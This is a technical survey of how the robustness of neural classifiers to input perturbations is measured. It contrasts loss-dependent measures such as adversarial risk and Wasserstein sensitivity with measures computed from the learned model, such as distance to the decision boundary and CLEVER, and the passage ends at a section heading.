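# Measuring the robustness of neural classifiers: loss-dependent measures and measures based on statistics of the learned model

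## What is measured, and the two ways of measuring it

A neural classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a file "malware" or "harmless". Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same when the input changes slightly. An attacker may choose the change deliberately, or it may come from an ordinary source such as sensor noise. Researchers measure robustness to compare networks, check whether a new training method helps, or find the classes on which a network is weakest.

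Robustness metrics do not all measure the same thing. Some score the change in the network's output with a loss function, the kind of formula that training uses to penalise wrong answers. Others are calculated from properties of the trained network, such as how far an input lies from the point where the prediction changes, or how steeply the outputs change with the input.

### From input to prediction

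Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split a classifier into two steps. The layers of the network turn an input $x$ into a vector of raw scores $z$, one per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit, because softmax keeps the order of the scores. With three classes and logits of 4, 2.5 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the network predicts class 1.

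An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers.

### Three losses

A loss takes the true label $y$ and the logits and returns one number, which is larger when the answer is worse. The plainest one is the 0–1 error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write it so that a tie between the true class and a rival counts as a mistake:

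$$\ell_{01}(y,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_y \le \max_{k \ne y} z_k \\ 0 & \text{if } z_y > \max_{k \ne y} z_k \end{cases}$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(y,z) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The margin loss compares the true class with its strongest rival:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(y,z) = \max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y$$

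This quantity is the negative of the true class's logit margin, so it is negative when the network is right and zero or positive when the network is wrong.

To see how the three differ, suppose class 1 is correct in the example above and a small change to the input moves the logits from (4, 2.5, 0) to (3, 2.8, 0). Cross-entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.63 and the margin loss from −1.5 to −0.2, while the 0–1 error stays at 0. A further small change, to (2.8, 3, 0), changes the prediction to class 2. The 0–1 error then rises to 1, but cross-entropy rises only to 0.83 and the margin loss to 0.2.

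The 0–1 error is what most people care about, but it is hard to optimise because it is flat everywhere except where it jumps, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move. Training algorithms and attacks therefore replace it with a smoother function called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The margin loss is closer to the actual decision, but *MMA Training* (2018) reports that its gradients were unstable in practice, and replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation. The gradient of this smoothed margin loss is proportional to the gradient of cross-entropy, so at any given input the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude.

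### Budget, robust accuracy and distance to the boundary

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, defines "slightly" as the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. A robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers used in cybersecurity, uses the standard form, in which the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and $L_0$ counts how many coordinates change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Le and colleagues use an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value shift by up to eight of its 255 steps.

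Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with $z(x)$ for the logits at $x$:

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell_{01}\big(y_i, z(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

Nobody can try every change to an image, so Croce and Hein (2020) run attacks and count the inputs for which no attack finds an adversarial example (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this estimate of robustness can be too high but never too low.

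Distance to the boundary turns the problem round: it asks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it at an input $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \ne \hat{k}(x)$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the predicted class. Neither a loss nor the true label appears in the definition. For a score over the whole network, they divide each distance by the length of $x$ and average over the data.

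Robust accuracy counts a correctly classified input as a success at budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when its distance to the boundary, $\Delta(x)$, is larger than $\varepsilon$ in the same norm. It counts a misclassified input as a failure at every budget, even though $\Delta(x)$ is still positive. A plot of robust accuracy against the budget therefore shows how the distances are distributed. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe using a binary search to find the smallest budget that makes the network misclassify each input, then plotting the percentage of inputs misclassified at each $\varepsilon$.

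There are several ways to boil the curve down. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) uses a pair of numbers, the frequency of adversarial examples within the budget and their severity, which is higher when those examples lie closer to the original inputs. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* averages accuracy under attack over all budgets up to a maximum and calls the result the Robustness Index:

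$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

If the attacks were perfect, this would equal the average distance to the boundary divided by $\varepsilon_{\max}$, with misclassified inputs counted as zero and distances capped at $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

### The two families

A loss-dependent measure takes its value from a chosen loss. Le and colleagues study the worst-case version. When each input has its own budget, it reads

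$$R(\varepsilon, \ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y_i, z(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

This quantity is one minus robust accuracy when $\ell$ is the 0–1 error, and it is what many attacks try to increase when $\ell$ is cross-entropy. A loss-dependent measure doesn't have to use the worst case. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) averages a loss over random perturbations, and offers the result as a complement to worst-case scores rather than a substitute.

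A model-statistics measure is computed from the network's outputs, gradients, weights or features, and its definition contains no loss. One example is the distance to the decision boundary, and CLEVER estimates a lower bound on that distance. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) uses the probability that the network keeps its original prediction under random noise, whether or not that prediction was right. Other examples are the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predicted probabilities change as the input changes, and the spread of a class's features inside the network.

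### Why this is not the split between attack-dependent and attack-independent measures

Most of the literature divides robustness measures differently, by whether they depend on a particular attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who introduced CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, object that an attack's success rates and perturbation sizes reflect the attack as well as the network. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.5 proves only that the smallest successful change is 0.5 or less, so a weak attack overstates the network's robustness. They want a score that needs no attack, preferably one that approximates a lower bound on the smallest successful change, a radius within which no adversarial example exists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, still sort existing metrics into attack-dependent ones and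 theoretically derived bounds.

This complaint is reasonable, but it is about how someone obtains the number, whereas loss-dependence is about what the number is. A measure can be open to the complaint without being loss-dependent, or the reverse.

The norm of the loss gradient needs a loss and no attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for attacking and defending classifiers, includes it under the name "loss sensitivity":

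$$\text{LS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\nabla_x \ell(y_i, z(x_i))\big\|_2$$

The manual calls this measure attack-independent, which is correct, since the computation takes one gradient per input and searches for nothing. But someone has to choose $\ell$ and supply the labels, and a different loss generally gives a different value. (The manual also describes the score as an estimate from the gradients of the logits, which fits poorly with its own formula.)

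Distance to the boundary is the reverse case. Its definition has no loss, yet the usual way to estimate it is an attack, and the attack often has a loss inside. Carlini and Wagner describe how Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image. They minimised

$$c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x')$$

over altered images $x'$, where the loss, commonly cross-entropy, is low when the network assigns $x'$ to the attacker's target class. Repeating the search with different values of $c$ then brings the change down to the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner's own attack keeps this recipe, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, identifies the one difference as a margin loss in place of cross-entropy. Once the altered image reaches the target class, that loss is zero and the search works purely on shrinking the change.

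But some attacks, such as DeepFool, don't use a loss. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, which makes the nearest boundary easy to compute. For a two-class linear score $w^\top x + b$, the distance to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$. The algorithm steps to that boundary, builds a new approximation there, and repeats until the prediction changes. It builds each approximation from the differences between logits and the gradients of those differences.

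Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, propose that robustness should be a property of the classifier and the classification problem, independent of the tool used to assess it. On this view, both attack success rates and the CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues are approximations of a proper measure. Tibo and colleagues also sort measures by whether they need the classifier alone, the classifier and the input distribution, or both of these and the labels.

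Following the principle, the loss column in the table below is based only on each measure's definition. "In practice" marks something that the usual estimate requires but the definition does not.

| Measure | Loss in its definition | Labels | Attack | Gradients | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0–1 error | yes | in practice | in practice | yes |
| Robustness Index | 0–1 error | yes | yes | depends on the attack | yes |
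| Worst-case cross-entropy | cross-entropy | yes | in practice | in practice | yes |
| Average loss under random changes | any chosen loss | yes | no | no | yes |
| Loss sensitivity | any chosen loss | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Average distance to the boundary | none | no | in practice | in practice | yes |
| Empirical robustness | none | no | yes | depends on the attack | yes |
| Chance of keeping the prediction under noise | none | no | no | no | yes |
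| CLEVER | none | no | no | yes | yes |
| Norm of the Fisher information matrix | none | no | no | yes | yes |
| Spread of a class's features | none | yes, to group inputs | no | no | yes |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | none | no | no | no | no |

Empirical robustness, from the toolbox manual, is the average relative size of the changes that one named attack needed, taken only over the inputs where it succeeded. It therefore depends on the attack and has no loss of its own. The measure in the last row is the product, over all layers, of the fastest rate at which each layer's output can change. It depends only on the weights, but Weng and colleagues note that the bound it gives is often very loose.

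Almost every other measure needs data, so its score can depend on which samples are used. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) criticise the plain average of distances over a validation set as statistically weak. They propose weighting the samples by difficulty to reduce this dependence.

### Borderline cases, and three questions

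The division by loss is a practical one, and some measures are borderline, most clearly the logit margin. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the logit margin loss as a metric of robustness, on the argument that a robust network needs either large margins or outputs that change slowly. Although it is called a loss, it is the difference between two of the network's outputs. Replacing the true label with the predicted class is enough to make it a model statistic.

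Robust accuracy is formally loss-dependent, because it is defined by the worst-case 0–1 error. But one could also compute it without a loss, given the exact distances to the decision boundary and which inputs the network classifies correctly. So an argument against cross-entropy as a measure of robustness doesn't automatically apply to robust accuracy, even though both are loss-dependent.

The two families differ on three questions. The first is invariance, or whether a score can change when the network's predictions stay the same at every input. The second is whether a measure gives better scores to more robust networks. Checking this requires a reference, usually robust accuracy at a stated budget, which comes from one of the two families being compared. The third is whether a measure correctly ranks the classes within a single network. A network can be more robust on trucks than on cats,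 but an average over all inputs hides the difference. A measure that ranks whole networks well might still rank their classes in the wrong order.

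## The case for measuring robustness through a loss

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* argues for comparing a network's answer on a changed input with the true label, and not with the network's original answer. It uses the example of a trivial network that gives every input the same label. A network that labels every image "cat", for instance, has no decision boundary, so noise never changes its answer. Compared only with its original answers, it would count as perfectly robust, even though it is wrong on nine out of ten CIFAR-10 images.

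The argument for measuring robustness through a loss is that errors do harm, some more than others, and a loss puts a number on that harm. The average loss over the data is the network's risk, which training also tries to reduce. A natural question about robustness is therefore how far the risk can rise when the inputs differ slightly from those expected. *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) studies this question for any problem that involves minimising an expected loss under a probability distribution that may be slightly wrong, including problems in option pricing, regression and neural networks.

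### Adversarial risk and its first-order form

Write $L(x,y)$ for the loss $\ell(y, z(x))$ of a fixed network at input $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial risk is the expected worst loss within the budget:

$$\text{AR}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The worst-case average that Le and colleagues study is an estimate of this quantity from $N$ test inputs.

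The maximum is hard to compute for a deep network, but a linear approximation gives it directly when the budget is small. Close to $x$,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \nabla_x L(x,y) \cdot \delta$$

and the attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible. The largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le 1$ is, by definition, the dual norm of $g$, written $\|g\|_*$. A budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_*$, and averaging over the data gives

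$$\text{AR}(\varepsilon) \approx \mathbb{E}[L(x,y)] + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_*$$

The dual of the $L_\infty$ norm is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, while the $L_2$ norm is its own dual. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker reaches the maximum by shifting every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its derivative. This is the fast gradient sign method, an early attack by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an $L_2$ budget, the average gradient norm is the quantity that the toolbox manual lists as "loss sensitivity", so that score is the rate at which adversarial risk starts to grow as the budget rises from zero.

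A two-class classifier with a linear logit margin illustrates the accuracy of the first-order formula. Suppose the absolute values of its weights sum to 10. Its cross-entropy at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.127 at $m = 2$. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker lower the margin by 0.314, which raises the loss to 0.170. The first-order formula gives 0.164, which is slightly too low because cross-entropy gets steeper as the margin shrinks. In a deep network, the gradient of the margin also varies with the input, so the error can be much larger.

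### From one budget per input to a budget for the whole data set

Adversarial risk lets an attacker change each input by up to the same amount. Bartl and colleagues limit only an average of the changes, so the attacker can leave most inputs alone and alter a few heavily.

The construction starts with a distance between distributions. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data and $\nu$ the distribution after someone has tampered with it. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability to move from each point $x$ to each point $x'$. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

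$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\inf_{\pi} \int \|x - x'\|^p \, d\pi(x,x')\Big)^{1/p}$$

The Wasserstein ball $B_\varepsilon(\mu)$ contains every distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. Equivalently, the attacker adds a random change $Z$ to each input, subject to $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^p \le \varepsilon^p$. A larger $p$ penalises big changes more heavily. In the limit $p = \infty$, no single change may exceed $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case risk over the ball is the ordinary adversarial risk.

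Next comes the worst expected loss over the ball:

$$V(\varepsilon) = \sup_{\nu \in B_\varepsilon(\mu)} \mathbb{E}_\nu[L]$$

Nobody can search all these distributions for a deep network. Bartl and colleagues instead work out how fast $V$ grows at $\varepsilon = 0$. For $1 < p < \infty$ and a loss with well-behaved gradients, they prove that

$$\Upsilon = V'(0) = \Big(\int \|\nabla_x L\|_*^q \, d\mu\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q = \frac{p}{p-1}$$

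(They attach the star to the transport cost and not to the gradient, which changes only the notation.)

The exponent $q$ comes from Hölder's inequality. To first order, the change $Z$ raises the expected loss by $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L \cdot Z]$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[\|\nabla_x L\|_* \|Z\|]$. Hölder's inequality bounds this expectation by $(\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x L\|_*^q)^{1/q}(\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^p)^{1/p}$, and the second factor is at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker reaches the bound by moving each input in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by a distance proportional to $\|\nabla_x L\|_*^{q-1}$.

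Suppose a data set has two images, with gradient norms of 1 and 7. With equal budgets ($p = \infty$, $q = 1$), the sensitivity is the average, 4. With $p = 2$, it is the root mean square, 5, because the attacker moves the first image by $0.2\varepsilon$ and the second by $1.4\varepsilon$. A lower $p$ makes the score depend more on the most fragile inputs.

In the original problem, Bartl and colleagues minimise the worst expected loss over all available actions, so the network's parameters can also change in response to the disturbance. They find that, for a small radius, re-optimising the parameters gives no first-order improvement over keeping those that were best for the undisturbed data. This result assumes that the original parameters minimise the expected loss, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. The formula for $\Upsilon$ holds without this assumption when the network is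 fixed, because there are no parameters to re-optimise.

### Independent of architecture and attack, but not of the loss

Bartl and colleagues describe their metric as independent of the architecture and of the algorithms for finding adversarial examples. Both claims are fair, because the same method applies to any network with suitable gradients, and their theorem gives the solution to the attacker's problem for small budgets, so there is no need to run an attack. But the metric still depends on the loss, as loss sensitivity does. In their example of a network with one hidden layer, the loss is $|y - \text{net}(x)|^p$, and the score is computed from its gradient.

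The chain rule separates the two ingredients:

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top \nabla_z \ell$$

The Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, belongs to the network. The vector $\nabla_z \ell$ depends on the choice of loss. For cross-entropy it is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. For the margin loss it is 1 at the strongest rival, −1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. At the logits (4, 2.5, 0) from the earlier example, with class 1 correct, cross-entropy gives about (−0.19, 0.18, 0.01) and the margin loss gives (−1, 1, 0). The same network at the same input therefore comes out roughly five times as sensitive under the margin loss. (Multiplying all the logits by a constant also changes the score, although every prediction stays the same.)

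The 0–1 error is the extreme case because its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so using it in the formula would give every network a sensitivity of zero. The theorem applies only to differentiable losses, which excludes the 0–1 error, so the sensitivity must always be computed with a surrogate loss.

Someone who wants to measure how bad errors are would not see using the loss as a defect. If two losses penalize errors differently, the same tampering should affect them differently. The word "independent" misleads only a reader who thinks $\Upsilon$ is a property of the network alone.

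### Applying the sensitivity to image classifiers

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the result to classification. It set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the attacker can alter images but not their labels. It also extended the formula to $p = \infty$.

They first turned it into an attack that takes repeated small steps along the best first-order change and, after each step, brings the altered data set back inside the Wasserstein ball. With $p = \infty$ and an $L_\infty$ budget, this reduces to projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack. With $p = 2$, the attack can shift budget between images, and in this case the choice of loss mattered a great deal.

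Bai and colleagues ran the $p = 2$ version at a budget of 8/255 against leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. With cross-entropy as the attack's loss, the networks kept an average accuracy of 61.32%. With the difference-of-logits-ratio loss from Croce and Hein they kept 79.00%. That loss is

$$\text{DLR}(y,z) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

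where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A modified version, which is zero for every misclassified image, brought accuracy down to 45.46%.

The true accuracy can't be close to 79.00%. Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, reduced the same networks to 57.66% with a budget of 8/255 for each image, and an attacker who can also shift budget between images should lower accuracy at least as much. The unmodified loss keeps increasing when the attack changes images that the network already gets wrong, so the attack wastes much of the shared budget on them. All three attacks estimate the same quantity, the accuracy on the worst distribution in the ball, and the gap between 45% and 79% comes entirely from the surrogate loss used in the attack.

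Bai and colleagues also used the sensitivity to estimate accuracy under attack without running a strong attack. Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $A_\varepsilon$ the accuracy on the worst distribution in the ball, and $W$ the average loss on misclassified images. Assume that a small attack mostly moves images from the correct group to the misclassified group and hardly changes the average loss within either group. A given rise in the average loss can then pay for only so many new errors, which leads to

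$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A} \;\ge\; \frac{W - V(\varepsilon)}{W - V(0)} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon \Upsilon}{W - V(0)}$$

up to an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. A companion upper bound comes from measuring the accuracy after the first-order attack.

Bai and colleagues compared these bounds with attacks on 60 networks for $L_\infty$ and 20 for $L_2$. Computing the bounds took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds per hundred images, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds. The bounds were reliable at small budgets. At 8/255, the standard budget for this data set, the lower bound exceeded the measured value for some networks, so it isn't guaranteed to hold there. Bai and colleagues warn against using their results for larger attacks.

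In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used the sensitivity to fine-tune five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs each. They generated the attacks with the modified logit-ratio loss but updated the weights with cross-entropy, because the modified loss is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for training. Accuracy under the $p = 2$ attack rose for all five networks, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. According to the abstract, ordinary robustness stayed at its original level, but accuracy under the equal-budget attack rose for two networks and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Clean accuracy fell for all five, by 1 to 3.6 points.

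### Averaging over noise instead of taking the worst case

Everything so far assumes an attacker who looks for the worst possible change to an input. Adversarial risk therefore depends only on the worst point in the input's neighbourhood, but noise from a camera sensor is not chosen to cause errors. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of a network that reads medical scans. It might resist every small change on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. A hospital would probably prefer a network that gets 95% of randomly perturbed scans right, even if an attacker could fool it more often.

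The paper's alternative, the statistically robust risk, replaces the maximum with an average over a chosen noise distribution $p(x' \mid x)$:

$$r_{\text{stat}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[L(x', y)\big]$$

With the 0–1 error, this measure is the probability of misclassifying a noisy input. Estimating it also takes little computation. The paper finds that one random perturbation per input is often enough, because the errors average out over a large data set. Training on this measure amounts to ordinary training with noisy inputs.

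The main experiment compared wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with uniform noise of two sizes, and adversarially with seven-step PGD. The smaller noise level and the attack budget were both 0.157, or roughly 8/255 in pixel values according to the paper. Each figure below is test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test inputs | Normal training | Noise training, 0.157 | Noise training, 0.5 | Adversarial training |
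|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.9 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Random noise up to 0.157 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Random noise up to 0.5 | 57.6 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, 0.157 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 40.1 |

Noise training beats adversarial training by 92.4% to 88.1% on the paper's own metric at the smaller noise level, but under attack it scores 0.2% against adversarial training's 40.1%. Both measures are loss-dependent and use the 0–1 error here, so the choice of loss alone doesn't determine which network is more robust. Someone also has to decide which changes to count and how to combine them.

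The 4.3-point gap also needs careful interpretation, because the adversarially trained network scored 88.1% both with and without the noise. It was less accurate to begin with, which is also why it scored below the normally trained network, whose accuracy did drop under noise. At the larger noise level, the adversarially trained network scored ten points higher than the network trained on the smaller noise.

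The experiment was published at a conference in 2021, and adversarial training has improved since. Bai and colleagues took five networks from RobustBench and fine-tuned them. Before fine-tuning, the networks had accuracies of 57% to 71% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and two had clean accuracy above 92%. Networks like those might close most of the gap, but the 2021 comparison can't show whether they would.

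The paper's other argument is that statistical robustness generalises better than adversarial robustness. The adversarially trained network reached 67.3% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 40.1% on test images, a gap of 27.2 points, while the gaps on clean and noisy images were all below 9 points. The paper's theory also suggests this difference, since its bound on the generalisation error of the statistically robust risk grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, while a complexity term for adversarial risk has a lower bound that grows with the square root of the input dimension.

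### A bound on the squared error under noise

The averaging approach has a close relative from this year. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the numeric inputs, scaled to each feature's own spread, and compute the mean squared error over the test set. The noise is random, so the error is random too. Their measure is the smallest level $\theta$ that the error stays below with high probability:

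$$\rho(\sigma, \alpha) = \min\{\theta : P(\text{MSE}_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha\}$$

They estimate it by simulation with $\alpha = 0.05$. This gives the 95th percentile, whereas the statistically robust risk is an average, but the two converge as the test set grows and the noise on different inputs cancels out. For classifiers they replace the squared error with the Brier score, which is half the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. The same definition therefore works for both regression and classification, which is an advantage over distance to the decision boundary, because a regression model has no boundary.

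Levene and Harris trained one network on each of five data sets, increased the noise level $\sigma$ from 0 to 1, and divided the network's error at each level by its error without noise. The resulting curves compare data sets, not competing networks. When all numeric features were perturbed, the error doubled at $\sigma \approx 0.15$ for the network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and at 0.30 for a breast cancer classifier. The error of a heart disease classifier had not doubled at $\sigma = 1$.

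But the heart disease network started from a Brier score of 0.106 and the MNIST network from 0.014. Even after doubling, the MNIST network's score is only about a quarter of the heart disease network's score on clean data. Dividing by the starting error favours networks that were poor to begin with, and it discards the absolute size of the loss, which was the reason for using a loss.

Their summary index can also hide early increases in error, because it rescales each fitted curve between its own lower and upper limits before comparing which curve stays lower. On this index, the most robust of the five models is a small regression model of cancer deaths, even though its error doubled at $\sigma \approx 0.05$, sooner than any of the others. The model's fitted upper limit is about 242 times its starting error, so the doubling barely raises its rescaled curve.

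### Bounds that hold beyond small budgets

The sensitivity $\Upsilon$ is a slope at zero, so it does not bound the worst expected loss. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) starts from this limitation and from the weakness of the usual alternative, which bounds how fast the loss can change. If the loss never changes faster than a rate $K$, the worst expected loss is at most $V(0) + K\varepsilon$ at every budget $\varepsilon$. This bound is often far too high because $K$ has to cover the steepest point of the loss, and some losses have no finite $K$.

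Chu replaces the straight line with a curve. For each data point, let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in the loss that a change of size at most $t$ can cause, and let $\Delta_{\max}(t)$ be the largest such rise over all the data points. An attacker with an average budget can mix small and large changes, so the average rise in loss is an average of values on or below this curve. Now draw the lowest concave curve $C$ that lies on or above $\Delta_{\max}$. By Jensen's inequality, an average of values of a concave curve is never more than its value at the average. So for $p = 1$,

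$$V(\varepsilon) - V(0) \le C(\varepsilon)$$

and a similar construction works for larger $p$. The bound needs neither a differentiable loss nor a maximum rate of change. It therefore also applies to the 0–1 error, where the gradient formula breaks down. For that loss and $p = \infty$, Chu shows that the companion lower bound plus the clean error rate is exactly the share of data points that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget.

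In this framework, the choice of loss can also determine whether the worst expected loss is finite. Chu considers a linear regression model with the loss $|y - \theta \cdot x|^{\alpha}$ and inputs that can take any value. The worst expected loss is finite if $\alpha \le p$, but infinite for every positive budget if $\alpha > p$.

When $p = 1$, an attacker can move a share $\eta$ of the data a distance $\varepsilon/\eta$, which uses an average budget of $\varepsilon$. The average absolute error then grows in proportion to $\eta \cdot \varepsilon/\eta = \varepsilon$, but the average squared error grows in proportion to $\eta \cdot (\varepsilon/\eta)^2 = \varepsilon^2/\eta$, which grows without bound as $\eta$ shrinks. So the same model, with the same data and budget, has a finite risk under absolute loss and an infinite risk under squared loss. The risk can't be infinite for ordinary images,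 because pixel values have a fixed range, but the example shows that a robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing the loss.

Computing the exact curve for a deep network is usually infeasible, so Chu defines a looser version, the adversarial score, which can be built layer by layer. The sigmoid function's slope is never more than 1/4, so a Lipschitz bound allows its output to change by up to 2 when its input changes by 8, although its output can never change by more than 1. The adversarial score gives a bound of 0.96. It can also distinguish between activation functions that share a Lipschitz constant, such as tanh and ReLU. Chu reports that on a real regression task the score was tighter than both the Lipschitz and the gradient-based certificates.

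Chu also questions the pessimism about how well networks generalise under attack. Unlike earlier bounds on the extra complexity of the adversarial problem, Chu's does not grow with the network's width or depth.

### What a common unit of cost makes possible

Accuracy and robustness usually come as separate numbers, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. A loss expresses both in the same unit, so they can be added, whereas an error rate and an average distance to the decision boundary cannot meaningfully be added. To first order, the worst expected loss is $V(0) + \varepsilon\Upsilon$, the loss on clean data plus the extra loss from tampering. Suppose one network has a clean loss of 0.30 and a sensitivity $\Upsilon$ of 5, and another has 0.40 and 1. The first is better for budgets $\varepsilon$ below 0.025, and the second is better for larger ones until the linear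 approximation fails.

A risk is also an average, so it applies to a whole data set as well as to a single input. Bai and colleagues use this to bound robustness on untested data. Training and test sets are samples from the same source, so with enough data they are close in Wasserstein distance, and a robustness bound on one implies a bound on the other.

For images, though, the guarantee is very weak. The bound on the distance shrinks as $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $n$ the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so doubling the data reduces the bound by about 0.02%.

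The argument from cost is at its most convincing when errors have clearly unequal consequences. Cross-entropy by itself isn't a cost that anyone pays, and people use it mainly because it trains well. But it is easy to add weights that do state a cost. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of a self-driving car, for which missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for one who isn't there. The corresponding loss is

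$$\ell(y,z) = -w(y) \log p_y$$

with a large weight $w$ for the class that the network must not miss. The paper tested this on MNIST by giving the digit 8 a weight of 100 and every other digit a weight of 1, and compared normal training with training on Gaussian noise.

Under noise, the normally trained network's weighted loss was several orders of magnitude higher than the noise-trained network's. The noise-trained network even had a lower loss on noisy test images than the normally trained one had on clean test images. The paper attributes this to normal training overfitting and making the network too confident that some images are not an 8, a mistake that the weighted loss multiplies by a hundred.

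## The case for measuring the learned function itself

The weight of 100 on the digit 8 depends on the application. Changing it to 50 gives the same network a different robustness score on the same images under the same noise. A score that depends on the loss is useful to a carmaker who knows how serious missing a pedestrian is, but less useful to a researcher who wants to find out what training did to a network, or to compare two networks before anyone has decided where to use them.

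Tibo and colleagues state the alternative most clearly. They complain that researchers often leave the meaning of "robustness" implicit in a loss function or an experimental protocol. Some papers find that robustness conflicts with accuracy and others find that it doesn't, partly because they measure different things. Tibo and colleagues instead postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a network can have either without the other, and that the definition of robustness must not depend on any tool for measuring it.

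### The chance of keeping the prediction

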